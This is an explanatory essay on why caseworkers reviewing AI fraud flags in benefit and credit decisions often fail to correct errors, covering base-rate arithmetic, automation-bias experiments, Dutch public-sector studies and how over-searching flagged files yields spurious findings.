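# Why human review does not reliably correct AI errors in benefit and credit decisions

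## What an AI flag tells a reviewer

Benefit agencies and lenders handle more cases than their staff can examine closely, so many of them use a statistical model to flag the ones that deserve a second look. An employee then usually checks the flagged file and decides whether to approve the benefit or loan. This arrangement, in which a person reviews the system's output before a decision takes effect, is commonly called a human in the loop.

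Agencies adopt human review largely because models make mistakes that can leave someone without rent money or under investigation for fraud, and they hope reviewers will catch those mistakes. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how reviewers behave, which is an empirical question, and partly on how strong a flag is as evidence, which is mostly a matter of calculation.

### From claim to decision

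*Universal Credit Advances Model*, published by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes how the department uses a model to detect fraudulent requests for advances. Universal Credit is a payment towards living costs for people on low incomes or out of work, and new claimants can ask for an advance to cover the wait until their first payment. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. For each new request, the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews all the available information and approves or declines them. The claimant can appeal.

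That probability is a score, which becomes a flag only when it passes a threshold somebody has chosen. For example, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool, unrelated to fraud, that searches claimants' messages for certain words and phrases, weights them to get a probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message if the result is over the threshold. Nothing about the claimant changes at the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found that in Amsterdam's trial of a welfare model, any score above 0.56 sent an application to an investigator, so 0.57 and 0.95 had the same consequence.

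A person who reviews a flag may be choosing whom to investigate, investigating, or deciding the case. Choosing whom to investigate means judging whether a case is worth somebody's time. Investigating means gathering facts, for example by asking for bank statements, interviewing the claimant or visiting the home. Deciding means applying the rules to those facts. A caseworker may do all three in one sitting, which makes it easy to lose track of which question they are answering. Lending has the same stages, as an underwriter may pick out an application, ask for payslips, and approve or refuse the loan. However, a benefit claim is already right or wrong when it is reviewed, whereas a loan is repaid or goes bad some time after the decision, so the underwriter can't look up the answer.

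### Ten thousand claims

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. Its model flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Correct claims | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which something is wrong, is 3%. The 970 false flags are on cases in which nothing is wrong. The 120 missed cases were not flagged, so a reviewer who opens only flagged cases will never see them. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, is 180 out of 1,150, or about 16%.

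The general formula, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance alerts, is Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of wrong cases that the model flags and q for the share of correct cases that it flags. Then

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)) = (0.60 × 0.03) / (0.60 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97) ≈ 0.16.

This is low, even though the model flags wrong claims six times as readily as correct ones, because there are about 32 correct claims for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many false flags. Doctors have misjudged similar odds. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, yet physicians have mistakenly answered 80%, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues recount in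 *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Psychologists call this error base rate neglect. A caseworker who made it with the invented model would think a flagged claim had a 60% chance of being wrong.

Real base rates vary a good deal between benefits. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, compared with 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and 2 in 100 State Pension claims. If the invented model flagged 60% of overpaid claims and 10% of the rest for each benefit, its precision would be about 61% for Universal Credit, 16% for Personal Independence Payment and 11% for State Pension. A reviewer who has learned how often flags are right for one benefit therefore can't assume the same rate for another. The DWP figures include honest mistakes by claimants and mistakes by officials as well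 as fraud, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the claimant was dishonest.

It is hard to tell whether a targeting exercise has worked without knowing the base rate. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives the results of Targeted Case Review, a large DWP programme of claim checks. Of the claims reviewed in 2024-25, 20% were incorrect, fewer than the department expected. In DWP's random samples, 21% of Universal Credit claims are overpaid, so it is not clear that the targeting beat chance, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different checks. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims an algorithm had marked as high risk were legitimate. That is a precision of about one in three, twice that of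 the invented model, but more than 200,000 people with legitimate claims were still investigated.

The invented flag is useful for choosing which claims to investigate, because 1,150 flagged claims include 180 wrong ones, while 1,150 claims chosen at random would include about 35. It is a very weak basis for deciding a claim, since refusing a claim because it was flagged would be a mistake five times in six. The flag gives an investigator a reason to open the file, but it is no evidence of which entry is wrong unless the system's output includes the reasons for it.

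Counted in cases, the reviewer's main job is therefore to clear innocent people, because the flagged cases include 970 of them and 180 wrong claims. A reviewer who cleared everyone without reading a page would be right 84% of the time, so any accuracy figure an agency quotes for its reviewers is best compared with 84%.

Reviewers may also fail to correct some of the 180 wrong claims they do see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the American food-aid programme, treats the chance that the AI flags an error and the chance that a reviewer then corrects it as separate steps, each at 80% in the main case. Together, these rates mean that 64% of the errors the AI could in principle detect are corrected. In the invented agency, reviewers who corrected 80% of the wrong claims they saw would correct 144 out of 300.

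Raising the threshold reduces false flags but leaves more wrong claims unflagged. Suppose a higher threshold flags 30% of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones. The agency now has 90 true flags and 194 false ones, a precision of 32%, and it misses 210 wrong claims instead of 120. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so the agency has to judge which kind does more harm when it sets the threshold.

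In practice an agency knows what its reviewers concluded about each flag, but not which flags are true. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances tool, a referral counts as correct when the employee who reviewed it refused payment. That is a natural measure, but it means that reviewers' errors affect the model's measured accuracy. If reviewers in the invented agency upheld all 180 true flags and wrongly upheld a tenth of the 970 false ones, their errors would raise the model's recorded precision to 24%, when only about 16% of its flags were true.

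### What the reviewer is supposed to add

The case for human review assumes that the person has information the machine lacks, uses it, and makes different mistakes. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* traces this idea to a list the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 of what men and machines each do best. In the modern version, machines supply speed while people supply context and judgement.

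If the assumption holds, the gain is large. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two alarms, if doctor and machine err independently, mean 83.1%. The same thing happens with benefit claims. Give the invented agency a reviewer who is no better than the model, objecting to 60% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, but whose errors have nothing to do with the model's. The reviewer upholds 108 of the true flags and 97 of the false ones. Precision goes from 16% to 53%, and 873 innocent people go home. (So do 72 claimants whose claims were wrong.)

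If the reviewer instead has only the data that the model has already used, and reads them the same way, the reviewer agrees with every flag and precision stays at 16%. Amin and colleagues measure where a real case falls between these extremes with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the reviewer already has. Agencies can influence this overlap. For instance, *Better Together?* (2025) reports that the designers of a child protection tool deliberately left information about current concerns to the workers.

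Reviewers who see an AI's answer may become less likely to correct its errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked paid raters and AI models 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or a plan of action unsafe. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet, one of the models, 65.3%. They got different questions wrong, so anyone who always picked the right source would have scored 78%. When raters were shown candidate answers from Sonnet, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, which is where a reviewer is supposed to help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters did better where Sonnet was right. These raters weren't caseworkers, and the comparison between conditions is observational.

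Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. If the final decision differs from the machine's only where the two disagree, the person must be right more often than wrong when overriding the machine, and the machine must be right more often than wrong when the person defers to it. The pair did better than both in three of the seven clinical studies they examined. In one of the failures, radiologists reading knee scans overrode a simulated AI 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Specialists judging bowel lesions overrode the AI 1,205 times, were right 954 times, and finished with higher accuracy than either the AI alone or their own unaided judgments.

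Reviewers may also err in the same direction as the AI. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. They also prove that this correlation matters more when the person is unsure how accurate the machine is, as caseworkers normally are. If the errors offset each other, some way of using the machine's advice is guaranteed to help, but if they coincide, that guarantee requires a more accurate machine or a less accurate person.

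Even a reviewer with good independent evidence must also be able to act on it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed. A model with 16% precision fails that standard badly if a flag means "refuse unless somebody objects". If a flag only moves a file up the queue, reviewers are expected to clear about five out of six flagged files.

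### Accepting too readily, searching too hard

Review of flagged cases can go wrong in two ways. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation with little checking. This is a form of automation bias, giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves, and experimenters have studied it for decades. A reviewer may also over-search, which here means examining a file harder because it was flagged. The reviewer may keep looking until something turns up, such as an undated form or an undeclared transfer from a relative, so a finding becomes more likely even when nothing is wrong. The result can be a spurious finding, an irregularity that the reviewer takes as confirming a false suspicion. There is much less direct evidence on over-search than on automation bias.

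A reviewer can overrate a flag by neglecting the base rate or by counting the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues call the second error correlation neglect, which means treating the machine's advice as independent of one's own evidence when the two share a source. Suppose the model flagged a claim because of a recent change of address and a new bank account. The reviewer opens the file, notices the same two changes, and takes them as confirmation of the flag. The reviewer's estimate of the chance that the flag is correct then rises from 16% to 53%. That increase would be justified if the reviewer's evidence were independent of the model's, but because it is the same evidence, the chance is still 16%.

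A reviewer who mistakes the flag's detection rate for its precision can easily go on to accept the flag. Suppose the file also contains an oddity that is twice as common in wrong claims as in correct ones. For a reviewer who starts from a 16% chance that the claim is wrong, the oddity raises that chance to 27%, which is a reason to ask the claimant a question. A reviewer who has made the mistake starts from 60% and reaches 75%, and refusing the claim begins to look sensible.

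The same starting point can keep a reviewer searching when the file looks clean. Suppose an ordinary check finds the fault in 80% of wrong claims, wrongly objects to 5% of correct ones, and errs independently of the model. About 958 of the 1,150 flagged claims would pass this check, and 36 of those would be wrong. That is under 4%, close to the base rate, and a good reason to close the file. A reviewer who started at 60% would still put the chance that the claim is wrong at 24% after the same clean check. That reviewer can take the clean file as a sign that the fault is well hidden, and think it diligent to keep looking.

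Even reviewers who know the base rate may approve flags without checking them properly if they have a quota to meet. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched welfare records against tax data between 2016 and 2019, many employees approved automated debt notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

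## How often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation

In experiments, people accept wrong recommendations even without a quota to meet, but at widely varying rates. In one Dutch experiment, civil servants followed an algorithm's doubtful score 5% of the time. In another experiment, inexperienced radiologists misjudged 80% of the mammograms for which a supposed AI had suggested the wrong category. Anyone who relies on reviewers to catch false flags needs to know whether caseworkers are more likely to resemble the civil servants or the radiologists.

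Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error means following an automated instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might stop a payment because of a flag that the bank statements in the file fully explain. An omission error means failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it, as when a caseworker checks only the rent figure that the system flagged and misses an undeclared job.

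### The cockpit experiments

Research on these errors began in aviation, where airlines had automated much of a pilot's monitoring work to reduce human error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the right response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were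 always accurate. Across the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six. An instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each wrong instruction.

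Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would rightly conclude that the aid was worth having, but it would miss that half of the remaining errors were on the 12 events where the aid failed, which are the events a human monitor is there to catch.

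The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Professional pilots also acted on a false warning in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real engine fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine when a false fire message appeared. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so asking reviewers how they treat warnings is a poor way to find out what they do.

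In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. A second crew member did not change the number of errors of either kind, although the co-pilots also had sums to do. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students in training that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

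*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that automation bias is partly a matter of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling, especially when the machine has been consistently reliable. They may even look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The review also concludes that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that practice and instructions do not eliminate the problem. If this is right, caseworkers are most likely to accept a wrong recommendation when they are busy and the system has worked well for months.

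### Experiments with medical AI

The aid in the flight simulator was crude by current standards. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and noted that research on automation bias with modern AI was still limited. Some of the most detailed recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with an established diagnosis.

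*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had scripted its recommendations. Nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

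As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but they were less accurate than people working without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means participants ended up agreeing with a wrong recommendation 42% of the time. Automation bias does not account for all of these errors, since some participants would have misheard the heart sound anyway.

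Schlicker and colleagues could estimate unaided accuracy because half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this group to resist the AI's errors better, but in the last block it got 52% correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the recommendation first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The group's initial answers were more accurate than its final ones and had not become significantly less accurate as the experiment went on, so its members must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

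Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and no evidence that it would have protected the participants.

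Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants' trust had slipped from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale by the end of a block in which the AI was never right.

In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants only eight, so they would have scored higher by agreeing with every recommendation. They therefore relied on the AI too little while it was working and too much after it broke down.

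Experience makes some difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

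| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Over the 40 later mammograms, these rates imply an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. The supposed AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the very experienced readers roughly matched it and the inexperienced readers did worse. When a suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. A hospital would not normally use a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures do not estimate the error rate in real clinics.

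*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger experiment that found a smaller effect. In that randomised study of 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect the clinicians from its errors.

### The same wrong mark from a machine and from a colleague

The medical experiments don't establish whether people defer to machines in particular or to any advice that seems authoritative. To find out, a researcher has to give people identical advice and vary only its supposed source.

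*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on how well 1,339 Greek teachers corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

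The teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points when it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, which is 22% of the error when the mark came from a colleague. They found no significant difference between the two sources for lenient marks.

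On these figures, a number already on the form influenced teachers much more than the added label saying it came from an AI. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off, so teachers corrected a little more than half of the harsh error when a colleague had made it, and slightly less when an AI had, even though the correct answer was more or less printed on the page. Part of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own views about what the work deserved.

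The effect for harsh marks is the relevant one for fraud checks, because a false flag is a harsh error about an innocent person. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will correct a false flag from a machine a little less than one from a colleague. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment took place in one country, with one piece of work per teacher and nothing at stake for a real student.

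Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a belief that the harsh AI marker was competent. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker whether the mark was harsh or lenient, and because they gave those ratings after they had graded the work. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, and no clear effect on the rest, but some of the estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Even so, the results give an agency no reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with technology will be its best checkers.

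### Three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias

The main evidence on the other side comes from public administration. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

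The scores and written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a favourable or mixed evaluation, and a different teacher had the worst evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how often participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. They reasoned that if people defer to machines, they should do this more often when the score comes from an algorithm.

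| Experiment | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, but among the citizens the source made no detectable difference. With both groups pooled, the rate for the consultants was 10.5% and the true rate for the algorithm could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%, so a small bias in either direction is possible but a large one is not.

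The civil servants answered just after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. Tax officials had selected claimants for checks with an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two sources was smaller and no longer significant. The civil servants were therefore probably wary because of the scandal more than because of any settled attitude to machines.

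That wariness looks like algorithm aversion, which means giving an automated recommendation less weight than it deserves. The civil servants did give the algorithm's score less weight than an equally accurate score from consultants. It is harder to tell whether they gave it less weight than it deserved, because the task has no right answer. Someone who believed the scores were 95% accurate might sensibly have dismissed the teacher with the 4. On that view, the large majority of participants in all three experiments gave the score too little weight, whoever had produced it. The experiments are good evidence that people do not automatically obey an algorithm, but they cannot show how often people catch its mistakes.

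### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, following a recommendation more readily when it matches what the reviewer already believes. In the second and third experiments, half of the participants saw a lowest-scoring teacher with a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, and the other half saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent. If a stereotype made the low score more believable, participants would follow it more often when it belonged to El Amrani.

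Citizens dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher more often when the teacher was named El Amrani (12.3%) than when the teacher had a Dutch name (8.6%). Civil servants dismissed El Amrani less often (5.0%) than a teacher with a Dutch name (8.3%).

The result for citizens is weaker than it first looks. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which only counts effects in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, so the one-sided test is defensible. Nearly all of the effect also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group, the name raised the dismissal rate from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the experiment offers very little evidence of selective adherence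 to an algorithm in particular.

El Amrani always had the lowest score, so the experiment also cannot distinguish participants who ignored the scores and were prejudiced against Moroccan names from participants who found the score more convincing because of the name. To tell them apart, it would need an additional version in which El Amrani had a high score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe American research on risk scores for criminal defendants. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. In Stevenson's study of Kentucky court records, judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. These findings make selective adherence plausible among officials too, even though Dutch civil servants showed the reverse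 pattern.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the reversal occurred because the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination against ethnic minorities. They acknowledge that some participants may instead have given the answer they thought looked best, especially as the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Either way, the civil servants took part while the country was discussing this mistake, and it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

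Selective adherence is a problem for people designing a review because an average override rate can hide it. Reviewers who override 30% of flags overall may override 40% for one group of claimants and 20% for another.

### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with access to a large language model and half with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have distrusted the model's answers or asked it the wrong questions, but either way they got little benefit from it.

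Cardiologists also missed cases that an AI had correctly flagged. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI help, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. The AI marked every severe case as highly probable, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly when they used it. Most of the remaining errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming.

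Language models may also make automation bias worse, because they write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

An agency that gets reviewers to accept fewer wrong recommendations may also cause them to reject more correct ones. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying or withholding the AI's advice could reduce over-reliance, but it also led people to reject correct advice or never see it, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

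### Why the results differ

Experiments disagree partly because they compare different things. Suppose reviewers make the wrong decision in 10% of cases without any advice, and in 40% when either a colleague or a machine gives them wrong advice. A researcher who compares the machine with no advice will report a large effect of automation, while one who compares it with the colleague will report none. Both are correct. An agency that wants to know how many of its model's errors will get past its reviewers needs the comparison with no advice. The comparison with a colleague matters if the agency is replacing tip-offs from staff with flags from a model.

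| Participants | Comparison | Where they could find the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator | An automated aid or no aid | On gauges and a map, away from the main task |
| Doctors and medical students | Accuracy before and after seeing the AI's advice | In the heart sound, if they could recognise it |
| Greek teachers | A mark from an AI or from a colleague | In a checklist on the same page |
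| Dutch citizens and civil servants | A score from an algorithm or from consultants | In a written evaluation in the same table |

The choice of comparison can't explain everything, because the Dutch participants rarely followed the score at all. Much of the rest is probably explained by how easy it was to see the contrary evidence. The Dutch participants made one decision, in their own time, with a plain-language evaluation next to the score. The flight students had to take their attention off a moving target to discover that an instruction was wrong, and the doctors had to rely on their own hearing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports more generally that people defer to an AI's output more often when it is harder to check. In this respect, a benefit file full of bank statements is more like the heart sounds than the material the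 Dutch participants saw.

The Greek teachers are an exception because they had the evidence in front of them and still left nearly half of the harsh error in place. One likely reason is that they could compromise. A teacher could raise a mark from 5 to 7 and feel they had corrected it, whereas a school board can only dismiss a teacher or keep them. Caseworkers face both kinds of decision. One who thinks an alleged overpayment of £3,000 is wrong may cut it to £1,500 even though the claimant owes nothing, and in a tally of overrides that would be counted as a success for human review.

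Expertise helps to the extent that it gives the reviewer better evidence than the machine's recommendation. Very experienced radiologists could often see that a suggestion was wrong. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, and professional pilots shut down a working engine. A caseworker with 20 years' service may know the rules far better than a new recruit and still have no better way to tell whether an unexplained deposit was a gift.

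Reviewers' prior beliefs about a system also affect whether they accept its recommendations. The scandal made Dutch civil servants more sceptical of an algorithm's score whether or not the score was right, and such general scepticism will lead reviewers to dismiss true flags along with false ones. A modest opinion of a system does not prevent over-reliance either. The flight students underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

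Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could defer more as they get used to algorithms that work well. Their participants made a single decision, whereas the flight students had dealt with dozens of correct prompts and the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began. Real caseworkers are more like the students and radiologists in this respect, since they may see flags from the same system every day.

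But fraud flags are wrong more often than nearly all of this advice. The flight aid was right on 88% of events, while only 16% of the hypothetical agency's flags are right. A reviewer who learned the truth about each case would soon notice this and might start dismissing flags without reading them. Reviewers usually see only their own conclusions, though, and someone who upholds a false flag will remember it as a true one. Most participants in the heart-sound study did not report any decline in an AI that had just been wrong ten times in a row, so an agency can't rely on caseworkers to realize from the files alone that most flags are false.

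## How a search after a flag can find fault in an innocent file

Most benefit files contain something that looks odd, and a caseworker who searches too hard after a flag will probably find it. So although checking the file instead of trusting the flag is the obvious remedy for automation bias, it can still lead to the wrong answer.

### From flag to finding

Suppose a model flags a woman who claims benefits as a single parent, and gives a score but no reasons. The caseworker has to guess why she was flagged, and an undeclared partner is an obvious guess. The caseworker set out to check whether anything was wrong with the claim, but now assumes there is a partner to find.

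In interviews for *The Making of an Expert Detective*, 35 experienced homicide investigators in Norway and the UK discussed a similar change. Certain decisions, typically to point out, arrest or charge somebody, could shift a detective's mindset from identifying a suspect to verifying one. When a file is flagged, somebody has been pointed out before the investigation begins.

Next, the caseworker looks for traces a partner would leave, such as a second name on a bill. This is a sensible way to find a real partner, but if the claimant has none, there are no traces to find, and the file is unlikely to contain a document that clears her. When her bank statements show nothing, the caseworker opens the tenancy agreement, then the school's list of emergency contacts, then her social media accounts.

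Eventually the caseworker finds something ambiguous. A man with a different surname sends the claimant £150 on the first of every month. He could be a half-brother repaying a loan, but to somebody looking for a partner the money looks like a share of the rent. The suspicion now seems confirmed, so the caseworker stops searching. While the records were clean, the caseworker had no such clear reason to stop, because the next one might have contained the evidence.

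Reviewers may also give clean records too little weight, because people tend to give more weight to finding evidence than to searching and finding none, even when both are equally informative. Psychologists call this the feature positive effect. *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence* describes a test of it on law students, who read a case file about a fistfight. The results only partly confirmed the predictions, so this explanation is plausible but not well established.

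### Real mistakes and false accusations

The caseworker has misread the £150, and the claimant did nothing wrong there. The same search might also reveal that she forgot to report a small pay rise. The agency is right to correct her payments for that, but the mistake is not evidence that she has a partner. It becomes a spurious finding if the caseworker records the flag as confirmed or treats the overpayment as a sign that she is dishonest.

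About a fifth of Universal Credit claims are overpaid through error or fraud, so a thorough search would often find an overpayment even in files picked at random. An investigator with a false suspicion therefore has a fair chance of finding a real error that seems to support it.

Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament from the state secretary for digitalisation, says that when an official finds an irregularity in a file that a risk model selected, the agency may change or stop the payment, or impose a fine. The state secretary admits that selection for fraud detection is not always easy to distinguish from selection for other purposes, such as correcting errors, partly because the same computer systems handle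 both services and enforcement. If the caseworker's screen has a single box for "irregularity found", the agency's statistics will count a forgotten pay rise and a hidden partner the same way.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose each check on a correct claim has a 2% chance of a misleading hit. The hit could be a fact with an innocent explanation, like the £150, or a slip that doesn't affect the payment, like an undated form. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n checks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 970 false flags in the invented agency, assuming the caseworker treats any hit as confirming the flag.

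| Checks per file | Chance of at least one misleading hit | Spurious findings among 970 correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 19 |
| 5 | 10% | 93 |
| 20 | 33% | 322 |
| 50 | 64% | 617 |

After 35 checks, a hit is more likely than not. A caseworker who kept checking until there was a hit would find one in every file, after an average of 50 checks. A year of bank statements can contain hundreds of transactions, and each one an investigator reads is a check.

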